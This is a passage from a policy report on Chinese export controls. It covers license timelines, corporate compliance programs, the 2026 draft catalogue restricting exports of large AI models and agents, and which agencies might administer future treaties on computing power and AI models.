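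The identity of the new buyer could matter more than the delay. MOFCOM put ten American entities on its control list in June 2026, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). If Teal Drones were the new buyer, Lark could not use an ordinary application. It would need to get special permission from MOFCOM and show that the sale was really necessary.

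#### An unlisted engine

If the engine for the original Brazilian buyer falls just below the technical threshold and Lark has no reason to suspect the buyer, Lark needs no license and can ship at once. But the engine may share a customs code with controlled models. Suppose customs has evidence that the engine may be controlled, and Lark receives a notice on November 2. Lark would have until November 11 to reply. If it sent a complete file that day, customs would have until December 2 to decide or refer the case. If MOFCOM received the full materials that day, it would have until December 23.

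An exporter without a license could therefore wait almost as long as one applying for a license. A written answer from MOFCOM before shipping would be useful evidence for Lark, though the regulation does not say that customs must follow it.

If Lark then learned that the buyer was building drones for a terrorist group, it would have to stop the sale and apply for a license, even though the engine is below the threshold. MOFCOM would almost certainly refuse the application.

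#### A referral to the State Council

Finally, suppose the engine is on the list and the buyer is unchanged, but on December 7 MOFCOM decides that the export could significantly affect national security and interests. It reports the case to the State Council for approval. Thirty of the 45 working days have passed, but the limit doesn't apply to such cases.

Lark cannot calculate a new deadline. It may not know that it needs one, because Article 17 does not require MOFCOM to tell an exporter about a referral. If December 28 passed without a decision, Lark would have to ask MOFCOM whether the case had gone to the State Council, was waiting for an expert's opinion or was simply late.

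## Guidance, training and compliance programs for exporters

The Chinese government relies mostly on companies to recognize their own controlled goods, although customs can catch some mistakes. It therefore publishes guidance, runs training and encourages internal compliance programs, which are a company's own procedures for screening exports and keeping records. Lark Engines, the invented company in the license example, applied to the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) because its engineers had compared their engine with the control list. If they had skipped that step, MOFCOM would have had no application to review, and the customs declaration would have described an ordinary engine.

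Controlled technology is harder to police because it often leaves China without passing customs. According to the Ministry of Commerce's *Guidelines for Internal Compliance for Export Control of Dual-use Items* (2021), a company can export technology by email, telephone or social media app, and storing controlled files in the cloud is also risky. A company needs a license to hire a foreigner to work on controlled technology or to publish information about it at a trade fair.

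### Publicity, training, advice and supervision

The authorities deal with exporters in four main ways.

| Activity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Telling companies in general about a rule | A city bulletin on new drone controls |
| Training | Teaching employees to apply the rules | A seminar on checking end users |
| Advice on a case | Answering a question about one product or sale | MOFCOM's reply on whether an engine is a dual-use item |
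| Supervision | Checking whether companies obey, and acting if they don't | An inspection or a warning letter |

MOFCOM both advises and supervises exporters, which may discourage some companies from asking questions. A company that asks for advice on a doubtful sale also gives information to the ministry that can punish it. Under Article 34 of the State Council's 2024 dual-use regulation, MOFCOM can call a company in for a "regulatory interview" or send it a warning letter if it finds a risk of illegal exports. The interview falls under the regulation's chapter on supervision and inspection, though it may sound like advice.

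Since July 1, 2026, any person or organization may report suspected violations involving strategic minerals (Mok, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce, Announcement No.26 of 2026*). The law firm Han Kun describes enforcement in 2025 as a way of guiding companies as well as supervising them, presumably because other exporters can learn from well-known cases what to avoid.

### From the 2007 opinions to the 2021 guidelines

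MOFCOM first published opinions on internal export control programs in August 2007. They had six elements: management commitment, organizational structure, a review process, a manual, training and recordkeeping, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Releases Guidelines on How to Develop Export Control Compliance Programs* (2021). On April 28, 2021, MOFCOM replaced them with Announcement No. 10, which contains short guiding opinions with detailed guidelines in an annex. The new version added risk assessment, contingency measures and audits.

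Compliance programs remained voluntary. The first draft of the Export Control Law would have required every exporter to have one, but the second draft dropped this requirement, and the final law only requires the authorities to issue guidelines. MOFCOM officials consulted companies in Shenzhen, Nanjing, Suzhou and Changzhou before revising the 2007 opinions. The revised version is laid out much like a 2019 European Union recommendation, so a multinational company can adapt a program it already has.

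The 2021 guidelines explain nine elements:

1. Policy statement: the head of the company signs a public promise to obey export control rules, and the company can ask employees to sign a matching pledge.
2. Organizational structure: a committee or chief compliance officer sets policy, and a compliance department independent of sales carries it out. The department can recommend that management veto a sale.
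3. Risk assessment: the company regularly reviews its products, customers, research, internal operations and outside partners for possible violations.
4. Screening procedures: employees check each deal before signing, at signing, when applying for a license and during delivery. They check the parties again before shipping, in case the government has added one to a list.
5. Contingency measures: employees and outsiders can report problems anonymously. The company investigates, and if necessary stops shipments, recalls goods in transit and informs the authorities.
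6. Training: engineers, buyers and salespeople learn what their own jobs require, and test results can count in annual appraisals.
7. Audits: internal or outside auditors compare what employees do with what the program requires, and follow up on earlier problems.
8. Recordkeeping: besides the contracts and end-user papers that the dual-use regulation now requires, the company keeps screening results, training records and notes of its contacts with officials.
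9. Management manual: employees can look up the procedures, the people responsible and the contact details of the authorities in one place.

The guidelines also list 22 warning signs. Lark should be suspicious, for instance, if a buyer offers more than the market price, wants to pay cash for expensive engines or refuses the usual installation and training. Other signs take more knowledge to spot, such as an order that doesn't fit the technical level of the buyer's country.

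Announcement No. 10 invites other businesses to set up similar programs. The full text, translated in CISTEC's *中国輸出管理法第5条に基づく両用品目輸出管理内部コンプライアンスガイドライン及び指導意見の公告について* (2021), mentions freight companies, customs brokers, online platforms, financial firms and research institutes. DLA Piper (2021) notes that including research institutes reinforces the law's reach over sensitive technology that companies disclose to foreigners inside China.

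Since December 2024, Article 36 of the dual-use regulation has also required service providers (freight companies, customs brokers, online platforms and financial firms) to tell MOFCOM promptly when they discover a suspected violation. Those that don't face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. The duty applies even if a company chooses not to have a compliance program.

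### What a company gains from a program

The main reward for a compliance program is the chance of a general license. This link predates the 2024 regulation. MOFCOM's 2009 rules on general licenses required an internal control system, and the 2021 opinions promised licensing benefits to companies with good programs.

The 2024 regulation changed how past penalties affect eligibility. Under the 2009 rules, any criminal or administrative penalty in the previous three years disqualified a company. Criminal penalties for dual-use violations now count however old they are, but minor administrative penalties no longer count.

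To get a general license under the 2009 rules, a company needs a compliance program, at least two years of experience exporting dual-use items, and a minimum number of earlier licenses. It must have received at least 40 a year for two years running to get a general license for several countries, or 30 a year for one that covers fixed end users in a single country. In an April 2026 report on general licenses, the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO) argues that these numbers still apply because they fill in a detail that the 2024 regulation leaves open. If so, Lark might never qualify, even with an excellent compliance program.

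MOFCOM publishes little about who gets these licenses. JETRO found press reports of three companies that had obtained them in December 2025: JL Mag Rare-Earth, Zhong Ke San Huan and Ningbo Yunsheng. All three are major makers of rare earth magnets.

A program can also reduce penalties, but only indirectly. The 2021 opinions provide for lighter administrative penalties if an exporter voluntarily removes or limits the harm from a violation. Crowell & Moring point out that merely having a program doesn't qualify a company for this leniency, although a good one helps it find the problem in time. They also warn that a program that exists only on paper could be worse than none. Zhao Deming and Jin Tingfeng of Global Law Office predicted in 2021 that a program might one day help a company avoid criminal prosecution.

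Employees now face more personal risk. Under State Council rules in force since September 15, 2026, MOFCOM and other departments can stop Chinese citizens from going abroad if those citizens have broken export control or technology trade rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. A commentary in the weekly bulletin of the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center notes that the rules set no maximum length for such a ban. It advises companies to keep records of foreign trips, training abroad and technology they hand over, because these records could help defend them in an investigation.

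### Websites, local offices and associations

MOFCOM launched an online information platform on export controls in 2021, according to the State Council Information Office. The website of its export control bureau carries the 2025 guide to license applications, which refers companies to the 2021 guidelines if they want to build a compliance program. The bureau also took comments by email, fax and letter on the draft license measures it posted in September 2025, according to the notice reproduced by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department.

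Provincial and city offices help explain the rules to companies. Under Announcement No. 10, MOFCOM organizes or supports provincial commerce departments and industry bodies in training exporters and helping them build compliance programs. Beijing's commerce bureau has posted the guidelines on its website. The Shenzhen center's bulletin of August 10, 2026 covered the new drone controls and the exit bans. It also reported American sanctions on a carbon fiber company in Yixing and explained that carbon fiber can be used in missile casings. A small manufacturer might learn from such a bulletin that its product is sensitive, but would still have to ask MOFCOM about its own goods.

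Industry associations can give more specific advice than a general guideline because they know their members' products. Article 8 of the 2024 regulation requires them to offer members information, advice and training on dual-use controls, in line with the law and their own charters. MOFCOM can also consult associations when it revises the control list. An association can warn officials that a proposed technical limit would cover harmless goods, then explain the final limit to its members, but its advice does not bind MOFCOM.

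Nuclear companies have separate guidance, the *Guidelines for Import and Export Compliance Mechanism Building of Nuclear Items*. The 2021 white paper mentions these guidelines without describing their contents or naming the agency that issued them. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) is the most likely issuer, since it receives all applications for nuclear exports. CAEA can also reach its exporters more easily than MOFCOM can, because it deals only with designated exporters, whereas almost any manufacturer might make a dual-use product.

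Foreign governments have also contributed. At a US-China seminar on export controls in Shanghai in September 2003, officials from MOFCOM, the CAEA, customs and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented China's rules and procedures. The white paper says that the two countries' seminars on identifying controlled goods were meant to share enforcement skills, so they probably helped customs officers more than exporters.

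### What the training figures measure

About 30,000 people a year took part in more than 20 training sessions and seminars, according to the 2021 white paper. That is an average of up to 1,500 people per event, which would leave little time to discuss individual products. The annual total counts participants, not companies, and may include some people more than once. It also doesn't show whether participants classified goods more accurately afterward or how well their companies complied.

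In 2005 Medeiros reported that China had held many national and provincial seminars for industry, but that the government was short of money and qualified people. He concluded that companies and officials needed more training. The later attendance figure suggests a larger effort, but Medeiros's summary gives no total to compare it with, and neither source measures how company behavior changed.

There seems to be no published survey of how many Chinese exporters have adopted a compliance program. MOFCOM could probably produce one, because Announcement No. 10 calls for it to have departments and institutions evaluate companies' programs. Those evaluations would be more useful than attendance figures, especially if the evaluators tested real transactions rather than just checking that a manual existed.

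Penalty counts would not show whether training improves compliance, since a rise could mean more violations or better detection. Comparing trained companies with untrained ones could also mislead, because companies that sign up may already be more careful. A province with more applicants than training places could choose participants by lottery. It could then use the same random inspections to compare how often applicants who were and weren't selected tried to ship controlled goods without a license.

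### Large state companies and small private traders

The guidelines are easiest for large companies to follow. A big state-owned manufacturer can staff a compliance committee, buy screening software, keep its auditors separate from its compliance department and pass the rules on to its suppliers. For example, the state arms group Norinco posts the government's list of dual-use items banned from export to North Korea on its procurement website. This makes the rules easier to find but is not evidence that the group or its suppliers follow them.

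Large state companies may also have less to fear from breaking the rules. Medeiros wrote in 2005 that MOFCOM officials appeared unwilling to investigate influential state-owned companies. Enforcement has expanded since then, but if officials are still reluctant, these companies could have little reason to follow even a thorough compliance manual.

A small private trader has the opposite problem. The owner may handle sales, screening and shipping alone, so nobody independent can object to a profitable deal. The guidelines let small and medium-sized companies do without a separate compliance department, and those with few resources can give the work to a single employee. But the 2021 opinions advise against letting one person decide alone whether a complicated transaction is legal. A trader with three employees could hardly follow that advice without asking MOFCOM or paying an outside expert.

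The trader also gains less from a full program, since it is unlikely to have the 30 or 40 licenses a year that the 2009 rules require for a general license. It would probably benefit more from the free list of warning signs and a quick answer from MOFCOM on whether a product needs a license. Such help is useful to traders who want to obey the rules, but it will not stop one who knowingly declares germanium lenses as ordinary glass.

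## Export rules for AI models and other technologies

A Chinese AI company can transfer its most valuable technology to a foreign buyer by sending the files or selling the business that owns them. China controls such transfers mainly through the technology catalogue, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issue together. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including those behind the largest models. The proposal does not seem to be final yet, but companies must already register certain exports of the technologies it lists.

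### Prohibited, restricted and free technologies

The catalogue lists technologies that are prohibited from export and restricted ones that need a license. For any other technology, the exporter only has to register the contract. The rules define a technology export as any transfer of technology from China to another country through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation, according to MOFCOM's explanation, translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). A battery maker that contributes its production process to a joint venture in Hungary is therefore exporting technology, even if it receives no payment.

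The catalogue dates from 2001, and the ministries revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The 2020 revision added technology for personalized recommendations, which uses data about people to choose what to show them. The US government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the new entry could have covered the app's algorithm. Experts advised companies like ByteDance to pause negotiations and complete the licensing procedure, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*.

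In July 2025 the ministries expanded the catalogue to include methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium, and lifted a ban on exporting traditional Chinese building techniques. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from Georgetown University's CSET, interprets the battery entries as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

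### Two approvals for one sale

An exporter of restricted technology needs approval twice, under the State Council's regulation on technology trade and the detailed measures that MOFCOM and MOST issued in 2009:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province.
2. The commerce department reviews the trade side of the deal, and the provincial science and technology department reviews the technology. They have 30 working days.
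3. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which is valid for three years. Only then may it hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract.
4. The exporter submits the signed contract. The commerce department has 15 working days to check it and decide on the license.
5. The contract takes effect when the department issues the license.

Officials can therefore stop a sale before the buyer and seller agree on a price, much as they can with arms exports. This also explains the advice to ByteDance, since a company that negotiates before applying has already broken the rules.

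Provincial officials have more power over technology exports than over exports of dual-use goods. MOFCOM decides applications for dual-use goods, even when a local office issues the license. A provincial department would probably still ask Beijing before approving the export of a leading AI model, because few provinces have the staff to assess one and a mistake would be embarrassing.

Exporters of controlled solar technology will need a license to deal with banks, tax offices, customs and the foreign exchange authorities, a MOFCOM spokesperson said in October 2026. A company without one could have trouble getting paid, even if it sent the technology by email and customs officers never saw it.

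### The proposal of October 2026

MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), issued jointly with MOST on October 16, proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

| Field | Additions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | Large models, agents, computing clusters, information processing |
| Solar power | 12 | Making polysilicon, wafers and cells |
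| Biomedicine | 5 | Cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs, disease-causing microbes |

Prohibited exports include AI that writes and continually alters malicious code, and production methods for certain advanced solar modules. AI that helps people find software security flaws is only restricted, perhaps because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

The controls apply to know-how and generally not to the products made with it. A solar company could still export panels from a controlled production line but could not freely sell the line itself, because the solar entries also cover key equipment that carries the controlled technology. In biomedicine, some licensing deals that leave ownership in China would get easier treatment.

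#### Large models

The draft sets three limits for large models. The core technology of a model becomes restricted if the model reaches any one of them, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang:

- Training the model took at least 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output.
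- The model's capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Three Chinese models are above the parameter limit: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit, but Rong (荣) counts it among the global top ten.

The ranking is the hardest of the three limits to apply. A company knows its model's size before release, but it may not know how the model compares with others until outsiders have tested it. The ranking also depends on which tests they use, and a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks as competitors release better ones.

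#### Training data

A model can also fall under the controls because of its training data. China's Data Security Law has a category of "important data", which could harm national security or the public interest if leaked, and a stricter category of "core data" for the most sensitive material. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on important data and prohibit exports of those trained on core data. The model's size makes no difference, according to 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. A small hospital model could therefore need a license even when a much larger chatbot does not.

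#### Agents, computing clusters and chips

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software along the way. 荣 lists three abilities, any one of which would make agent technology restricted:

| Ability | Minimum scale | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on its own | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | 80 percent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 percent success on the subtasks |
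| Working with other agents | At least 60 agents at the same time | 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes |
| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools | 90 percent accuracy in choosing tools and 90 percent success when combining three or more |

These limits seem low for late 2026, when leading agents often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many commercial products might reach at least one of them. The draft would prohibit the export of any such agent built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.

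The draft covers high-speed connections between the chips or machines in large computing clusters, which are groups of processors that work together, for example to train a model. It also covers the design of AI processors, including chips with 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional structures, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These designs place several chips side by side on a shared base or stack them, which shortens the distance data has to travel. 荣 puts the chip and cluster technologies in the restricted group, so companies could still apply to export them.

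### Estimating the training computation

A developer can estimate whether a model is near the 10^26 limit with a standard formula:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model learns from. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The 6 is approximate. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

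One hypothetical model has 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, and a second has 200 billion active parameters and 90 trillion training tokens.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 90 trillion |
| Training computation | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Total parameters | 2.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
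| Limit reached | Parameters | Computation |

The first model uses only about a fourteenth of the computation limit, but it is still restricted because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. 荣 counts all parameters toward the 2 trillion limit, including inactive ones. The developer could stay below both limits by training a smaller model with the same computation, but that model would still be restricted if it ranked in the top ten.

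The second model is only 8 percent above the computation limit, so the method of counting matters. The formula leaves out failed runs and any reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results. If the developer had stopped at 80 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit. Including the computation from a long stage of reinforcement learning could then push the total over it.

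### Online access, foreign servers and open releases

Chinese companies sell AI abroad in several ways, and the draft treats them differently. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who sends questions to a model through a website, an app or an API (a connection between two programs) gets answers but not the model. MOFCOM does not regard this as exporting model technology.

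Putting a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export because the model's weights, the files of learned numbers it runs on, leave China. Anyone who obtained those files could run the model without the company's help and might be able to alter it.

The draft provides for automatic licenses in lower-risk cases, such as a company running the model on its own foreign cloud servers. Chinese companies could also get them if they build and run their own computing centers abroad, have their chips made there, do joint research with foreign resources or help to write international standards. MOFCOM expects these exports to go ahead almost as soon as the company applies.

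The same automatic license would apply to new open releases, in which a developer publishes its technology for anyone to use. The controls don't cover technology that is already public. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes between past and future releases. 荣 expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, despite its high ranking, because its weights were already public. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so this exemption doesn't apply to it.

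If a developer releases a model's weights but keeps its training code and methods secret, the exemption probably doesn't cover the code and methods. The developer could then need a full license to sell them to a foreign company, even if that company had already downloaded the weights for free.

The table compares the draft with the registration duty that already applies. It assumes that the model would be restricted but not prohibited.

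| Activity | Under the draft catalogue | Registration now |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model online | Not an export of model technology | Not among the listed situations |
| A lightweight version runs on a customer's own device | Not an export of model technology | Not clearly among the listed situations |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic license possible | Required if it transfers or licenses the technology to a foreign subsidiary |
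| A foreign company runs the model on its servers | Export, with an ordinary license | Required if the developer licenses the technology |
| The developer publishes a new open model | Export, with an automatic license | Probably required as a form of licensing |
| A foreign company buys the developer | Probably an export, since the rules cover transfers through investment | Required |

The exception for lightweight versions on customers' devices is surprising, because the model files leave China. MOFCOM may assume that a model small enough for a phone has lost the abilities that made the original sensitive. That assumption is reasonable for a reduced copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model, but less so for a small model trained on important data.

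### The registration duty already in force

Companies have had to register since October 16, 2026, the day of the announcement. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Announcement No. 48 requires registration in four situations:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign person or company.
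- MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case.

The rules also cover exports that had begun but were not complete on October 16. Exporters file on MOFCOM's central online platform, not with the provincial commerce department. They identify themselves and the recipient, and report the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

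Registering an export is different from getting a license for it, because the announcement sets no period for a review and no grounds for refusal. A company that has registered can apparently go ahead unless another law prevents it, and this seems to be true even for the 14 technologies that the draft would prohibit. MOFCOM says it wants to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks. It will also be able to see from the register which companies are rushing to complete deals before the rules tighten.

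The ministries began both the consultation and the registration "upon approval", but did not say who gave it. The approval probably came from the State Council, because the Foreign Trade Law gives the Central Military Commission no role in the catalogue.

The comment period closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on November 2. A few weeks without a decision would not be unusual, since the ministries took more than six months to finalize their previous draft, from January 2 to July 15, 2025. On the same timetable, the AI entries would become final in late April 2027.

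### Talks with AI companies

Officials discussed the controls with companies for months before publishing the draft. Closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models began in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). MOFCOM led the talks, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options discussed ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

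The draft is closer to the lighter end of that range. It does not restrict online access, it gives open releases automatic licenses, and only models trained on core data would have to stay in China. The companies may have helped bring this about. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published draft dealt well with many of the companies' concerns. But 玉渊谭天 was trying to calm fears of a Chinese "AI ban", so it had little reason to report complaints that officials had ignored.

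玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed their registrations by October 23 and had then gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. The report does not identify the technologies or which company did what, but it shows that registration could take a week or less. It also suggests that officials regard an open release as licensing technology for use abroad, since none of the four situations in the announcement mentions open releases by name.

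The move from registration to licensing may matter more for later models than for these. Once open releases need a license, even an automatic one, the ministries can slow or stop them without a new law by changing the conditions for automatic approval. They could do this to keep a particularly capable model in China.

### Manus and the power over foreign takeovers

The best-known case of China stopping an AI deal did not involve the technology catalogue. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent, became popular in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, according to 荣.

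In April 2026 the NDRC office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Under rules in force since 2021, the NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead these reviews, and they can make an investor sell what it has bought and restore the earlier situation. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

The office used its power over foreign investment, not exports. Export licensing would have suited the case poorly because Manus had already moved to Singapore. By the time Meta made its offer, much of the technology had probably left China, and no Chinese exporter was waiting for permission to send it. An investment review could address the change of ownership itself.

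The registration duty now applies earlier. If a company like Manus has agent technology on the proposed list, it has to tell MOFCOM before transferring or licensing it to a new Singapore company. A later sale of a Chinese owner to Meta would be a change of control and would also need registration. Separate rules on Chinese investment abroad, in force since July 2026, focus on how companies move shares and people out of the country, while the catalogue lists the technologies the state wants to protect.

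### Security and industrial policy

MOFCOM presents the AI controls as a security measure. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defense or government systems, and said the controls should help keep AI under human control. The entries on core and important data also make sense as security policy, because a foreign company with a model's weights might be able to extract some of its training data.

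The limits also have some foreign precedent. A US rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft. It also exempted published weights. The US government withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

Chinese analysts gave Global Times a more commercial explanation. They said China used to depend on imported technology but now also exports it, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaving the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as part of China's competition with Washington, which combines both motives.

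The solar entries fit the commercial explanation best. MOFCOM points to the use of solar technology in spacecraft, defense and unmanned equipment, but one restricted item is engineering for polysilicon plants that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line. Such plants mainly help a country make solar panels cheaply, and a military that needed a few panels for satellites could buy them elsewhere.

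The rules for large models also fit industrial policy better than a strict effort to keep dangerous technology from spreading. A developer could publish the weights of a model above 10^26 FLOP with an automatic license, which would let criminals anywhere download it, but would need an ordinary license to sell the same model privately to one well-known foreign company. If misuse were the main worry, the open release would deserve the closer review.

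Open releases let foreign competitors study and copy Chinese work, which a government concerned only with protecting its industry might not want. Beijing probably accepts this because open models attract users and developers abroad while the company, its staff and its next model stay in China. The sale of Manus would have moved all three to an American owner.

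## Which bodies would administer duties on computing power and AI models

No treaty yet requires China to declare its computing power, report the training of AI models or open those models to foreign testers. Even the Washington summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Any answer about who would administer such duties is therefore an inference from Chinese agencies' current powers and from how China carries out older treaties.

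China and the United States have made looser pledges. In November 2024 the White House said that Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and President Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither pledge limits chips or computation, so a Chinese ministry would have nothing to count under either. A worldwide treaty also looks distant. In Shenzhen the same week, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

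### Seven tasks for the administrators

A treaty on computing power and AI models could create at least seven tasks, which need different kinds of authority.

| Task | What officials would have to do | Closest existing power |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centers and chips | Count large computing sites and the processors in them | The industry ministry (MIIT), with the state planning agency (NDRC) and customs |
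| Registering training runs | Record who trains a large model, where and with how much computation | MIIT and the science ministry (MOST), through ethics registration |
| Testing models | Find out what a model can do | The Cyberspace Administration (CAC), for services open to the public |
| Inspecting sites | Compare a company's declaration with its machines and records | MIIT and the CAC, each for the companies it regulates |
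| Controlling transfers | License exports of chips, model weights and know-how | The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), with MOST and customs |
| Reporting abroad | Send declarations to foreign governments and answer their questions | The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) or MOFCOM |
| Handling military systems | Do all of this for the armed forces | The Central Military Commission (CMC) |

Registering and inspecting training runs would take more technical work than the table suggests. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the American researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against it. Governments would also track who owns the chips, to prevent training on undeclared ones. In China, this scheme would require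 chipmakers, data center operators, AI developers and customs to cooperate, and no single ministry has authority over all four.

### The Cyberspace Administration's filings

The CAC mostly regulates AI that reaches the public. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a provider to file its algorithm and assess its security if the service can sway public opinion or mobilize people, according to the law firm Han Kun. Rules from January 2023 on AI-generated text, images and voices extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind such services. The interim measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, apply the same test to chatbots and similar products.

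Shanghai announced three newly filed generative AI services in June 2026, and Beijing announced two more in July, according to Yicai headlines. Officials who inspect a provider under the 2023 measures can ask where its training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. A treaty inspector would want some of the same information.

The CAC also has experience with testing models. Technical requirements that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of them. Because the tests mainly cover banned political content, discrimination and similar problems, a model could pass them easily and still be good at breaking into a power grid.

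The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a very large model and use it only for its own research without filing anything. Companies also file by service rather than by training run. Ten apps can use one model, and a failed run may use months of computation without producing any service.

The CAC is a Party office, so it may get cooperation from other agencies more easily than an ordinary ministry would. But it has much less experience with the kind of regular foreign inspection that China accepts under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

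### The industry ministry and the ethics measures of 2026

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and oversees the electronics industry, including chipmakers. Companies that sell data center services need a telecom license from the ministry or one of its provincial offices. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, estimates the country's computing capacity and tests AI products.

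These records were not designed for arms control. A company that builds a data center only for its own use may not need a telecom license, and some of the largest training clusters could be in such data centers. National capacity estimates also don't show how many chips a particular company used in a given month.

The AI ethics measures of 2026 come closer to a register of training runs. Ten departments issued them jointly, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The document is dated March 20, and MIIT announced it on April 3. A bulletin from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has the full text. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

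A company, university or hospital that does such work must have an ethics committee, and each project goes through these steps:

1. The project leader applies with a research plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to follow the rules. The plan describes the funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected products.
2. The committee decides within 30 days, or longer in complicated cases. At least five members must attend the meeting, and the committee needs experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.
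3. If the project is on a special list, outside experts review the committee's opinion within another 30 days.
4. The committee makes its final decision and checks the project again at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list.

The committee considers, among other things, whether users can control the system and step in, whether the developer has an emergency plan, and whether others can use its logs to trace each stage of the model's development. Those logs would help an inspector reconstruct a training run. But the plan doesn't have to state the number of chips or the total computation.

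The special list has three entries, according to 中国电子报, a newspaper for the electronics industry:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A large chatbot probably falls under the second entry, but a model of the same size trained to design computer chips may fall under none, because the list is based on what a system does and not on how much computation training it took.

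Article 26 creates another gap by letting a project skip the outside review if existing rules on filing, registration or approval already make ethics a condition or part of supervision. A public chatbot could therefore go through the CAC's filing instead. Article 26 doesn't expressly waive the separate duty in Article 30 to register listed projects on a national platform, so the government might still have a record of the project.

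Article 21 is the most useful provision for a future treaty because it lets MIIT and MOST, working with other departments, revise the list as needed. They could add training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a new law, then require applicants to report the chips, location and expected computation.

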